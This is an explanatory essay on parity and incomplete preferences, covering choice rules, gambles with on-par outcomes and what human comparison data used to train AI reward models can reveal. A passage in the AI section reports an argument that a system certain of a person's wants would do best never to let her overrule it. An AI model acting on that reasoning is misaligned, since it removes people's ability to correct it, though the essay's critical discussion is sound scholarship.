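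The undominated rule never leaves a person without a choice, but it excludes z only if certain gaps are impermissible. Suppose a fourth traveller cannot decide between the other three orderings, and prefers one trip to another only when all three rank it higher. Her ordering leaves z undominated, so if it is permissible too, the rule permits z. In general, if the ordering by betterness is itself a permissible preference ordering, the undominated rule permits every maximal option.

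A condition that Rabinowicz proposes in Andersson and Herlitz's collection suggests a solution. He argues that if a person may fill the gaps in her ordering, it should contain exactly the preferences shared by all the completions in some set of permissible ones. The undecided traveller is then neutral between several ways of making up her mind. Whichever she chooses, she will prefer some other option to z. So it seems reasonable to ask which options are top in at least one permissible completion, and to use the undominated rule only where a gap is required and no completion is permissible.

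### Levi's admissibility

The American philosopher Isaac Levi developed a rule of this kind for other purposes. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argues that people often have to choose without having balanced their different values, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. His rule of E-admissibility, first proposed in 1974, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair of probability and utility assignments that the person has not ruled out. When outcomes are certain, this is the rule "top in some ordering", with utility assignments in place of preference orderings.

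Levi's set represents one person's unresolved conflict, whereas K represents what anyone may prefer. But Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* also argues that comparing options two at a time cannot always settle which of them one may choose, using the distinction between options that are second worst and options that are not. Kenya is an example, since Ana and Ben both rank it second out of three whether it scores 45 or 55, but it is best on some weighting between theirs only if it scores 55.

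So it matters whether the weightings between Ana's and Ben's are permissible. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* notes that Levi requires the set of permissible probability assignments to be convex, which means that any mixture of two permissible assignments is also permissible. Suppose the same holds for weightings. If one trip scores higher than another at both 30 and 70 per cent, it also scores higher at every weighting in between. Adding the intermediate weightings therefore never changes which trips are better than which, and someone who used only the partial order would have no reason to care about convexity. But adding them does change what one may choose. Kenya at 55 is never top under Ana's and Ben's orderings alone, but it is top under some of the intermediate ones.

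### Consistency between menus

Economists have found conditions that separate these rules without mentioning preferences at all. The conditions concern how a person's choices from one menu relate to her choices from another, where she may regard several options on a menu as choosable:

- **Chernoff's condition:** an option that is choosable from a menu is also choosable from any smaller menu that contains it.
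- **Expansion:** an option that is choosable from each of two menus is also choosable from the two menus combined.
- **Aizerman's condition:** removing options that were not choosable does not make any other option choosable.

Maximality satisfies all three. The rule "top in some ordering" satisfies the first and third when the orderings are complete, but it violates expansion. Kenya at 45 is top for Ben when the only other trip is Australia, and top for Ana when the only other trip is South Africa, but it is never top when all three trips are available.

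Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that choices satisfy the first two conditions if and only if a single relation between options can generate them, a result that *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) restates. So no partial order, and no other ranking of pairs, could produce the choices that the rule "top in some ordering" permits in Kenya's case. This also follows directly from the case, because both options are choosable from every pair. The relation would therefore have to leave all three unranked, which would make all three choosable from the full menu.

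In a theorem that Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski published in 1981, a list of complete orderings takes the place of the single relation. The theorem concerns choices that satisfy Charles Plott's condition of path independence. Suppose a traveller has two brochures. She can choose from both together, or first make a shortlist from one and then choose from the shortlist and the other brochure. Her choices are path independent if both methods always give the same result. As *Choice and Market Design* (2021) states the theorem, choices are path independent if and only if there is a list of complete orderings such that the choosable options are always those at the top of at least one ordering.

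*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) states that choices satisfy Chernoff's and Aizerman's conditions if and only if they are the tops of a set of orderings, and that if they also satisfy expansion, they are the undominated options of a single ranking that may have gaps. So the dispute between maximality and "top in some ordering" is about whether to accept expansion. In Kenya's case, expansion, reasonable as it sounds, would have us combine Ben's reason for preferring Kenya to Australia with Ana's reason for preferring it to South Africa, and no permissible weighting supports both.

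The two rules sometimes permit the same choices. Danilov and Koshevoy note in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* that the maximal options of a partial order are exactly the options that are top in some complete ordering that agrees with it. For a maximal option, one such ordering puts everything better than it first, then the option itself, and then everything else. Since nothing on the menu is better than the option, it comes before all the alternatives. So if K contains every complete ordering that agrees with betterness, it permits the same choices as the partial order. It permits fewer only if some of those orderings are impermissible.

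Even then, the choices may be the same. Danilov and Koshevoy show how to add orderings to a set without changing what is choosable from any menu. One can build a new ordering from two in the set by repeatedly picking the highest remaining item in either of them. For example, a-b-c and c-b-a yield a-c-b and c-a-b. On any menu, the top item in the new ordering is also the top item in one of the old ones, so it was already choosable. Likewise, the four rankings of the painters with Mondrian first or last permit the same choices from every menu as all six rankings do. The link between Monet and Cézanne makes a difference only when someone chooses more than once.

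### A series of choices

The best-known problem with choosing more than once arises even for a partial order. Cleo's two swaps, from Australia with the $100 bonus to South Africa and then to Australia without the bonus, left her with a worse trip than the one she started with. Herlitz, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, points out that a rule permitting any maximal option at each step permits such a series. If someone then offers her the bonus back for $60, she ought to accept, since $100 is worth more than $60. She then has her original trip and $60 less, and she can repeat the swaps and lose more. Herlitz observes that maximality would permit a person to ruin herself in this way and gain nothing. Requiring each choice to be top in some ordering does not prevent this, because the first swap is to the top option in Ben's ordering and the second is to the top option in Ana's.

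A traveller who sticks to one ordering avoids the loss if that ordering is complete over the options she meets. No permissible ordering supports both swaps, because it would have to rank South Africa at least as high as Australia with the bonus, and plain Australia at least as high as South Africa. By transitivity, it would then rank plain Australia at least as high as Australia with the bonus, even though the bonus makes the trip better. A traveller with Ben's ordering would make the first swap and refuse the second, and one with Ana's would refuse the first. But Cleo's ordering has a gap between South Africa and each Australian trip, so she could stick to it and make both swaps without ever swapping a trip for one she likes less.

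Foresight is another possible remedy. If the traveller knew that she would make the second swap, she would see that the first leads to plain Australia and would refuse it. But maximality permits her to make the second swap or decline it, so she can't use it to predict what she will do. A simpler remedy is to remember which trips she has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them. This works even for Cleo, and it requires only a partial order.

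Remembering earlier choices is not enough to prevent losses that are spread over separate choices. Suppose that a traveller goes to Fiji this year when she could have gone to Botswana, and to Namibia next year when she could have gone to Barbados. Each choice is permissible on its own, and Namibia is not worse than Botswana, the trip she gave up. If the scores for the two holidays add up, she gets 70 points of beaches and 60 of wildlife, whereas Botswana followed by Barbados would have given her 90 and 80. Her choices violate the link between the two pairs, and she could not have made both if she had kept to a single weighting.

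This is the best case for saying that linked preferences matter in practice, but it does not show that a person must never change her ordering. As with Sartre's student, a traveller who has come to care more about wildlife since last year has not obviously made a mistake, although a planner who books both holidays on the same day probably has. In the painters' case, someone who picks a Monet over a Mondrian and later a Mondrian over a Cézanne violates the link, but it is less clear that this harms her, since she need not end up with anything worse than she could have had.

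Another way to choose between maximal options is to use a second criterion, but some criteria can lead to inconsistent choices. In Herlitz's example, a Chablis is more enjoyable than a Pinot Grigio, and a Bordeaux is neither more nor less enjoyable than either. The Pinot Grigio is the most environmentally friendly, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. Someone who picks the most environmentally friendly of the maximally enjoyable wines will choose the Bordeaux from all three. If the shop runs out of Chablis, the Pinot Grigio becomes maximal, and she will choose it over the Bordeaux. This violates Chernoff's condition.

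The environmental ranking puts the Pinot Grigio above the Chablis, which no permissible ordering by enjoyment does. To avoid this, Herlitz suggests that a second criterion should yield only preference orderings that are permissible given the original ranking. This works, but a partial order would again be enough, since any complete ordering that agrees with it would be acceptable. K, by contrast, may exclude some of those orderings because they combine preferences that no reasonable weighting supports.

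### The cost of the larger model

For four items, K could be any of more than 16 million sets of complete orderings without ties, whereas there are only 219 partial orders. For five items, the number of sets has 37 digits. But nobody would list the orderings one by one. In the holiday example, two limits on the weight for beaches and a few scores generate the whole class.

But each of those numbers needs a justification. Rabinowicz derives opposite permissible preferences from equally justified weightings, so one has to explain why a 70 per cent weight on beaches is reasonable and 75 per cent is not, and why the scores are right. A person who only wants a partial order can judge each pair directly and leave the hard ones unranked. She also never has to decide between K and K′, which no judgement about a single pair could settle.

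Mistakes can also spread further in the larger model. Betterness requires unanimity, so wrongly admitting one ordering can remove many betterness relations at once. If we admitted the ordering of a traveller who disliked receiving money, no trip would be better with the $100 bonus than without it. Wrongly excluding an ordering can turn parity into betterness for every pair on which only that ordering disagreed with the rest.

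## Choosing between gambles whose outcomes are on a par

So far every option has had a known outcome. Many real choices involve gambles, and a ranking of outcomes does not determine how to rank gambles between them. Suppose Ana can go to Kenya for certain, or let a fair coin decide between Australia, which she scores at 70, and South Africa, which she scores at 30. The coin toss is worth 50 points on average. Her ordering of the trips is the same whether Kenya scores 45 or 55, but if her points measure how much she cares about each trip, she should prefer the toss in the first case and Kenya in the second.

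Ben ranks the trips in the opposite order, and the toss is worth 50 points to him as well. So if Ana's and Ben's are the only permissible orderings of the trips, K is the same whether Kenya scores 45 or 55. Yet everyone ought to prefer the toss if Kenya scores 45, and Kenya if it scores 55.

### Sets of utility functions

The standard way to rank gambles is by expected value, the probability-weighted average of the numbers that a utility function assigns to their outcomes. These numbers must represent how large the differences between outcomes are, not just how the outcomes are ordered. Doubling all of them, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the ranking of gambles, but squaring them may.

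If we replace the permissible orderings with a set of permissible utility functions, the definitions carry over:

- One gamble is **better** than another if every permissible function gives it the higher expected value.
- Two gambles are **on a par** if one permissible function gives the first a higher expected value and another gives the second a higher one.

A trip that is certain counts as a gamble with one outcome, so the same definitions cover trips.

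A set of functions can also represent one person's incomplete preferences, if she prefers one gamble to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) cites theorems showing that any preferences that satisfy certain standard axioms can be represented this way. The most important axiom is Independence, which says that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after the same chance of a third gamble is mixed into each. Much of the work on risk concerns gaps in such a person's preferences, but most of the arguments apply equally to things on a par.

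### Two boxes and one bonus

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raised the problem that dominates this literature. In a version with the two trips, a fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for Australia and which holds one for South Africa. Someone then adds $100 to the left box, and you may take either box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Australia and $100 | South Africa and $100 |
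| Right box | South Africa | Australia |

However the coin landed, the contents of the two boxes are on a par. But every permissible function favours the left box. Ana gives its possible contents 71 and 31 points, and Ben gives them 31 and 71, so for both of them the left box is worth 51 on average, while the right box is worth 50.

One of Hare's arguments for the left box doesn't use such numbers. It introduces a third box that holds the Australia voucher on heads and the South Africa voucher on tails, with no money. The left box is better than the third however the coin landed, since it contains the same voucher and $100 more. The third box is exactly as good as the right one, because a fair coin gives both the same chances of the same trips. So the left box is better than the right one.

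We can reach the same verdict with a single partial order by comparing the boxes' distributions of outcomes instead of comparing the boxes state by state. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as great a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and a greater chance for some outcome. Both boxes offer a one-half chance of something at least as good as plain Australia, but only the left box offers any chance of something at least as good as Australia with $100. The same is true of South Africa, so the left box dominates, as Ralf Bader pointed out in 2018. Hare's case therefore gives no reason to replace the partial order with a set of functions.

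A slight bias in the coin does separate them. If heads has a 51 per cent probability, the left box is worth 50.6 to Ben and the right box 50.4, while Ana favours the left box by more. The left box is also worth more on every weighting between theirs, so it is still better. But it no longer dominates, because it offers only a 49 per cent chance of something at least as good as plain South Africa, while the right box offers 51 per cent. At 52 per cent, Ben favours the right box, so the boxes are on a par.

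This tolerance for small biases depends on the limits on the weightings. Hare's theory permits an option if it has the highest expected value under some function that fits the person's preferences. Ittay Nissan-Rozen objected that this makes the right box permissible as soon as the coin is biased at all. If nothing limits how much better one trip may be than the other, some function will always make the difference large enough for even a tiny bias to outweigh the bonus.

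### Rabinowicz on risk

In *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Rabinowicz also concludes that the left box is better when the outcomes are on a par. His argument uses orderings, not utilities. Ana ranks Australia with the bonus first, then Australia, then South Africa with the bonus, then South Africa.

1. On heads, the left box holds her first choice and the right box her fourth.
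2. On tails, the right box holds her second choice and the left box her third.
3. In any assignment of numbers that fits her ordering, the difference between first and fourth is greater than the difference between second and third.
4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she ought to prefer the left box.

The argument for Ben is symmetrical. Neither coin result favours the right box in any other complete ordering that ranks each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it. Orderings with gaps that a person may fill in also favour the left box, by Rabinowicz's condition on such gaps.

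Rabinowicz also considers an objection based on regret. Someone who took Hare's imaginary third box would know that the left box would certainly have been better, whereas someone who took the right box would not. The same voucher may therefore be worth less in the third box. He answers by adding a fourth box, which holds the contents of the right box plus $100. The right box and the third box then each have an alternative that is certainly better, so they no longer differ in this way.

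Rabinowicz's solution does not extend to incomparable outcomes, which no permissible preference ordering ranks against each other. His example is the painful death of one's mother or of one's father, with slightly less suffering in place of the bonus. He finds it compelling that two gambles are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state, and equally compelling that swapping outcomes between equally likely states does not change a gamble's value. The two principles conflict here, and he does not know which to give up.

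### What if you could look inside?

If you opened both boxes, you would have no reason to prefer the contents of the left one. Hare considered the argument that you may therefore defer to your better-informed self, but he rejected it. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, accepts a principle with the same result, that you need not choose one option over the other if you are certain that neither will bring about more value. She points out that every decision theory then defended for parity violates this principle. In her view, insisting on the left box means caring about expected value for its own sake, when what matters is the value you actually get.

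Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that deference fails even where nothing is on a par. Suppose one ticket wins a prize if a coin lands heads and another wins the same prize if it lands tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know that your informed self would not be. Defenders of deference must explain why you may adopt your informed self's lack of preference but not her lack of indifference.

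They also offer a different account of what it means to care only about outcomes. On this account, any reason to choose a gamble must come from some respect in which its outcomes are preferable, even if none of them is preferable overall. The two boxes offer the same chances of beaches and of wildlife, but a traveller who takes the left one is certain to get an extra $100. This seems to be the right answer to Schoenfield.

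Opponents could still deny that the right box and the third box are equally good. Francis and Gustafsson defend this step with a further argument. Take a third outcome that is worse than both trips in every respect, such as a week in an airport. Nobody should care whether heads brings Australia and tails the airport or the reverse, since these outcomes are easy to compare. The same goes for South Africa and the airport. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

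| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Australia | South Africa | airport |
| Second | airport | South Africa | Australia |
| Third | South Africa | airport | Australia |
| Fourth | South Africa | Australia | airport |

Swapping the airport with one of the trips turns each gamble into the next, so you should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between the first and the fourth. Those two differ only in which of states 1 and 2 gives Australia and which gives South Africa. If we may ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome, swapping the trips makes no difference either.

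Another drawback of the best-developed theory that permits taking the right box is that it lets a person evaluate the outcomes in different states with different utility functions. Lederman imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and has no exact rate of exchange between them. On this theory, she may refuse a coin toss that would win her a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. She can evaluate heads with a function on which matchsticks hardly matter, and tails with one on which they matter a great deal. No sensible person would refuse the toss for that reason, and the toss involves no hard comparison, since only matchsticks are at stake.

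### A toss between two plans

In an invented example, the partial order and the set of functions lead to different results even with a fair coin. Plans A, B and C score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.5, 4.5) on two values. Any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on the first value is permissible, and the second value gets the rest.

| Weight on first value | A | B | C | Fair toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
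| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Like Kenya at 45, C is on a par with both alternatives but never the best. The toss is worth 5 under every weight, so it is better than C. This does not follow from the partial order of the plans, since no plan is better than another, or from comparing distributions, since neither prize of the toss is at least as good as C. If C scored 5.5 on both values, every pair of plans would still be on a par, but C would be better than the toss. So no rule that uses only the partial order and the probabilities can get both cases right. Rabinowicz's argument from orderings does not settle the matter either, because an ordering of A, C and B does not determine whether C is closer to the top or the bottom.

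Lederman's main puzzle has the same structure. Mira may keep what she has or play the "Hard Game". On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She prefers neither result to what she has, but on average the game brings her one more of each. She cares as much about each extra marble or matchstick as about the last, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. Lederman derives a preference for the game without assuming a set of functions:

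1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a fair toss to win or lose four matchsticks. The same is true of a toss for four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die on which the four results are winning four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, winning four marbles and losing four marbles.
3. Now improve the die. Whenever she loses four matchsticks she also gets four marbles, and whenever she loses four marbles she also gets four matchsticks. She prefers the improved die to what she has.
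4. On two faces of the improved die she gains four marbles and loses either four matchsticks or none. This is worth the same to her as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two faces are likewise worth the same as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved die and the Hard Game, so she prefers the game to what she has.

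### Better than C, though neither prize is

The conclusion violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance: one gamble is preferable to another only if some prize of the first is preferable to some prize of the second. This violation is the most serious objection to judging gambles by the unanimity of expected values. Unlike Schoenfield's principle, Negative Dominance allows a preference for the left box, because Australia with $100 is better than plain Australia. But if Mira has no preference between what she has and either prize of the Hard Game, it is hard to explain why she should prefer a coin toss between those prizes to what she has.

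Permissible preferences explain the case of the three plans. Someone who gives the first value a weight of 0.7 prefers the toss to C because she prefers A to C, while someone who gives it a weight of 0.3 prefers the toss because she prefers B to C. A utility function can give the toss a higher expected value than C only if it gives at least one of the prizes a higher value than C. So each person with a permissible utility function satisfies Negative Dominance. Betterness violates it because people prefer the toss to C for different reasons.

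This explanation does not help Mira directly, since she prefers neither prize. She could use it if her gap were indecision between several complete rankings, each favouring one of the prizes. Lederman notes that the preference for the game is easier to explain if "better" is merely indeterminate. It may then be determinate that the game is better, even though neither prize is determinately better than the other. He adds that Levi's rule, which excludes an option like C from the full menu because it is never best, would make the preference for the toss reasonable. But he finds it implausible to exclude an option that one may choose over each of the others separately.

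Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about pay and holiday. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another offers an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, would presumably prefer the first job, even if she did not prefer it to either of the second job's possible packages. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance puts too much weight on how outcomes rank overall and too little on the features that make people care about them.

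One can keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman describes a theory on which a gamble is worth its average only if the person can rank all its prizes against one another. The theory respects stochastic dominance, so it favours the left box, but it lets Mira decline the Hard Game, most plausibly by rejecting the fifth step of the derivation. Lederman is not satisfied with this either, because the usual reason for rejecting Independence is that people may dislike risk, and Mira does not.

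The conflict also arises between people. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider two people who may each become an artist or a banker, neither life being better than the other. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly happier artists on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, because each has the same chance of being an artist but would be a happier one. But no outcome of the second seems better than any outcome of the first, since two artists are not better or worse than an artist and a banker.

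Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that either one of the two lives must be better or they must be equally good. They say the most natural way to resist the argument is to give up Negative Dominance. The principle also faces a problem even when all outcomes are comparable. With infinitely many possible outcomes, one lottery can give every possible person a better prospect than a second lottery does, even though total welfare is certain to be negative in the first and positive in the second. This undermines Negative Dominance only as much as it undermines the principle that what is better for each person is better overall.

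Even if Negative Dominance is false, whether the toss is better than C depends on how the scores measure value. If each value counted as the square root of its score, every pair of plans would still be on a par, but C would be worth 2.12 under every weight and the toss only 1.58. If both ways of measuring are permissible, the toss and C are on a par as well. To conclude that the toss is better, one has to defend the scale as well as the range of weights. People's rankings of the three plans provide little evidence about the scale.

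## What human comparison data can show about parity

Companies that train AI systems collect a lot of data on people's preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a common way to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on such data. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the one she prefers. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The person usually has to pick one of the answers and cannot say that she is unable to compare them.

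### One score for each answer

A standard way to fit the scores uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(x) and s(y) are the scores of two options, then:

- probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing x is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if x leads by 1 and to 95 per cent if x leads by 3. The best-fitting scores are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

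In an invented example, let x be the trip to Australia, x+ the same trip with a $100 bonus, and y the trip to South Africa. People split evenly between x and y and between x+ and y, but 95 per cent choose x+ over x. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for x+, 0 for y and −0.66 for x.

| Choice | Share of people | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| x+ over x | 95% | 79% |
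| x+ over y | 50% | 66% |
| x over y | 50% | 34% |

No other scores would fit all three rows. The even splits between x and y and between x+ and y require all three options to have the same score. But then the model would also predict an even split between x+ and x. More data would not help, nor would a different formula that predicted an even split only for equal scores. This is the small-improvement argument again, with equal scores in place of equal goodness.

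A system trained on these scores would treat x+ as better than y and y as better than x, although people were evenly divided about both pairs. Suppose we add y+, South Africa with a $100 bonus, and 95 per cent choose it over y, while people split evenly whenever the countries differ. The best-fitting scores then predict that 72.5 per cent will choose x+ over x, and that the same share will choose x+ over y.

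Two sets of scores fit the data much better. Suppose half the people give x+, x and y the scores 13, 10 and 0, and the other half give them 3, 0 and 13. In both halves, 95 per cent choose x+ over x. With or without the bonus, nearly everyone in the first half chooses Australia over South Africa, and nearly everyone in the second half chooses South Africa. These choices reproduce the original data almost exactly.

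### What an even split may mean

The data fit the hypothesis that people have opposite preferences and that the trips are on a par, but an even split can also arise in other ways. The table shows what further questions should reveal in each case, assuming that people's preferences are permissible.

| Reason for the split | If x improves slightly | If people may answer "I can't compare them" | If one person chooses repeatedly |
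|---|---|---|---|
| Equal goodness | most people choose x+ | few do, if they can also report a tie | her choice varies |
| Parity | the split stays roughly even | some may, but nobody has to | she usually repeats her choice |
| Incomparability with a forced pick | the split stays roughly even | most do | her choice varies |
| Ignorance | the split stays roughly even | many do | her choice may change as she learns more |
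| Noise | it depends on how noisy this comparison is | few do | her choice varies |

A small improvement is a good test for equal goodness if all comparisons are equally noisy. If x and y were equally good and 95 per cent of people chose x+ over x, about 95 per cent should choose x+ over y. But people's errors may be larger when they compare very different things. If the errors were twenty times as large for trips to different countries, only about 53 per cent would choose x+ over y, and it would take a large sample to distinguish that from an even split.

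Forcing people to choose can itself produce this pattern. Benavoli and colleagues imagine someone who evaluates options by two utility functions. When the functions conflict and she has to choose, she combines them using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. They prove that her choices look approximately like those of someone who has a single utility function and makes random errors. The apparent errors are larger when the two functions conflict.

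Suppose a traveller's weight on beaches averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On the earlier scores for beaches and wildlife, the difference between the totals for Australia and South Africa averages zero, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the bonus adds one point, she chooses Australia with the bonus over South Africa about 52 per cent of the time, but she always chooses Australia with the bonus over Australia without it. None of her choices is a mistake, yet anyone who fitted a single score to each trip would have to treat her as prone to error.

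Benavoli and colleagues conclude from this that if an AI system is certain of what a person wants and also regards her as prone to error, then by its own estimate it does best never to let her overrule it. They therefore describe the current way of collecting preferences as "flawed from the start". However, their conclusion depends on the system's certainty, because a system that was unsure what she wanted might still defer to her.

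The traveller with a varying weight also shows why repeated choices can mislead. She sometimes chooses Australia and sometimes South Africa, as an indifferent person might, but each time she prefers the trip she chooses. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times each, without feedback, to test two other explanations of such changes, that people learn to choose more consistently or that they are indifferent between some of the options.

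The size of a split can depend on how researchers ask the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which 48 per cent of 104 people chose one option over another. A different group of 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing value to make the two options equally attractive, and only 12 per cent of their answers favoured the same option. An even split may therefore reflect the method as much as the options.

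Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that choices alone cannot show what people value when options are incommensurable. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then formed a preference by deliberating. This is right about a single choice, but a pattern of choices can tell us more, because people who are indifferent between two cities should prefer one of them if it is slightly improved.

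### Letting people decline to choose

Economists have tested whether people use other answers when they can. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them. An algorithm used these rankings, including ties, to predict what each participant would choose in a question she had not seen, and this prediction could determine her bonus. It ignored "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give that answer only when they had no preference to report.

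Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but only 2 to 3 per cent of all answers were "don't know". People seemed to distinguish this answer from a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two equally, and fewer than 1 per cent answered "don't know". In a separate group of 200 people, 36 per cent answered "don't know" when each gamble contained a different unknown payment, and about half did so when the payments were complicated formulas. The gambles that people could not rank also tended to differ more from each other than those they ranked equally.

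Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether ignorance explained the answers. Among people who were unsure how likely the word was to be a verb, 43 per cent used the "don't know" option at least once, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. When the experimenters stated the probability, the figure was still 37 per cent. Most of the indecision therefore seems to come from people's attitudes to risk rather than their beliefs about the word.

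Another check in the study resembles a small-improvement test. If someone cannot rank gamble A against a reference gamble B, she should not prefer B to A+, a gamble that pays more than A whatever happens. Of the strict preferences people expressed in such cases, 87 per cent favoured A+, as they should. The figure was similar, at 89 per cent, when people had ranked A and B as equal, so the check does not distinguish being unable to rank two gambles from being indifferent between them. A proper test would improve A slightly and ask whether people still could not rank it against B.

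The same participants also compared the gambles without the option to report a tie or indecision. These forced choices contradicted 14 per cent of the strict preferences they expressed when they could decline to choose. Reversals were more common in comparisons that more people said they could not rank, with correlations of about 0.8. Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at 4.0 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for strict preferences when people could decline.

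Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals show people have gaps in their preferences that they were unaware of, and on this reading 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence, because if every strict preference had a 14 per cent chance of reversing by accident, someone who expressed forty of them would almost certainly reverse at least one. The correlations are more informative, but they could also arise if people made more errors in harder comparisons.

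Other ways of measuring indecision give very different results. The earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review include one in which about 10 per cent of people were indecisive and another in which 87 per cent reported being unsure at some point. In an experiment with headsets, 35 per cent paid a small cost to postpone a choice. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) found that a model of transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most people who postponed choices better than a model of complete preferences did.

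Some experiments let people leave the choice to chance, but a decision to do so can also have several causes. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Participants could choose a bet or let chance decide between the two. For each bet, they also gave the lowest known chance of winning they would accept in its place, and they could answer with a range. Someone who is indifferent between the bets should answer 50 per cent for both. Someone with complete preferences may instead randomise to hedge against relying on one uncertain judgement, but that motive also limits which ranges she can give.

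People randomised in 63 per cent of the rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these cases and hedging another 38 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent did not fit even a very general model of complete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) used a related design in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. About half their participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicted, and mistakes could not explain this behaviour.

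Halevy and colleagues' experiment shows how little choices alone reveal. People picked the larger of two squares 58 per cent of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55 per cent of the time, not a significant difference. But half of them gave exactly 50 per cent for both bets on the squares, while only 18 per cent did so for the rectangles, where 54 per cent gave at least one range. The areas were nearly the same in both pairs, but comparing rectangles means weighing height against width. One of the rectangles was larger, though, so people can be unable to rank two bets merely because they don't know which shape is larger.

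Forced choices can hide ties as well as gaps in people's preferences. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose several items at once from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose a whole menu might receive a random card from it, which would not bother a person who was indifferent between them all. Complete preferences could approximately explain the choices of 100 participants, 83 per cent of whom counted as indifferent between at least two cards. But the analysis assumes that choosing everything expresses indifference, and a person who could not compare two cards might also choose both.

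These experiments look for gaps in individual preferences, whereas parity requires opposite preferences to be permissible. Two gambles could be on a par even if nobody answered "I don't know", because cautious and adventurous people might each have a complete ordering. The rarity of that answer in Nielsen and Rigotti's data is therefore not evidence against parity. A more relevant finding would be that people consistently gave opposite answers and that small improvements did not change those answers.

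Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" option would help in large surveys, because respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference. A small group of experts might manage this but would not represent everyone else. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that ordinary people can at least tell a tie from not knowing. If the survey includes small improvements to the options, respondents also don't need to understand the theory, because the researcher can classify the pairs from their answers.

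### Learning from more than one answer

A learning method has to represent the extra answers as something other than ties. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds "indecisive" as a third response, but still assumes that each person has a single utility function. Under one simple rule of this kind, which Benavoli and colleagues also discuss, a person declines to choose whenever the scores of two options differ by no more than a fixed threshold.

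This rule can handle one small improvement. If the threshold is 1, and x, y and x+ have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, then a person prefers x+ to x but cannot decide between y and either of them. But the rule fails when both trips have a bonus:

1. Since people prefer x+ to x and y+ to y, each of these leads must exceed the threshold. Together they exceed twice the threshold.
2. Since people cannot decide between x+ and y, or between y+ and x, neither of these leads may exceed the threshold. Together they are at most twice the threshold.
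3. Both totals equal s(x+) + s(y+) − s(x) − s(y), so they cannot differ.

The same four trips were a counterexample to Gert's ranges for the same reason, since a score with a fixed threshold is in effect a range of fixed length.

Benavoli and colleagues avoid this problem by learning several utility functions. They tested the method on a simulated person with two hidden functions. From each menu, she returned every option that was best on at least one function, so she returned two options when the functions disagreed about which was best. From 100 such choices, the method closely recovered how each function ordered the options. It does not learn strengths of preference, which choices between gambles require. It also assumes that no two options are exactly tied, so it would misclassify equally good options as a conflict between the functions.

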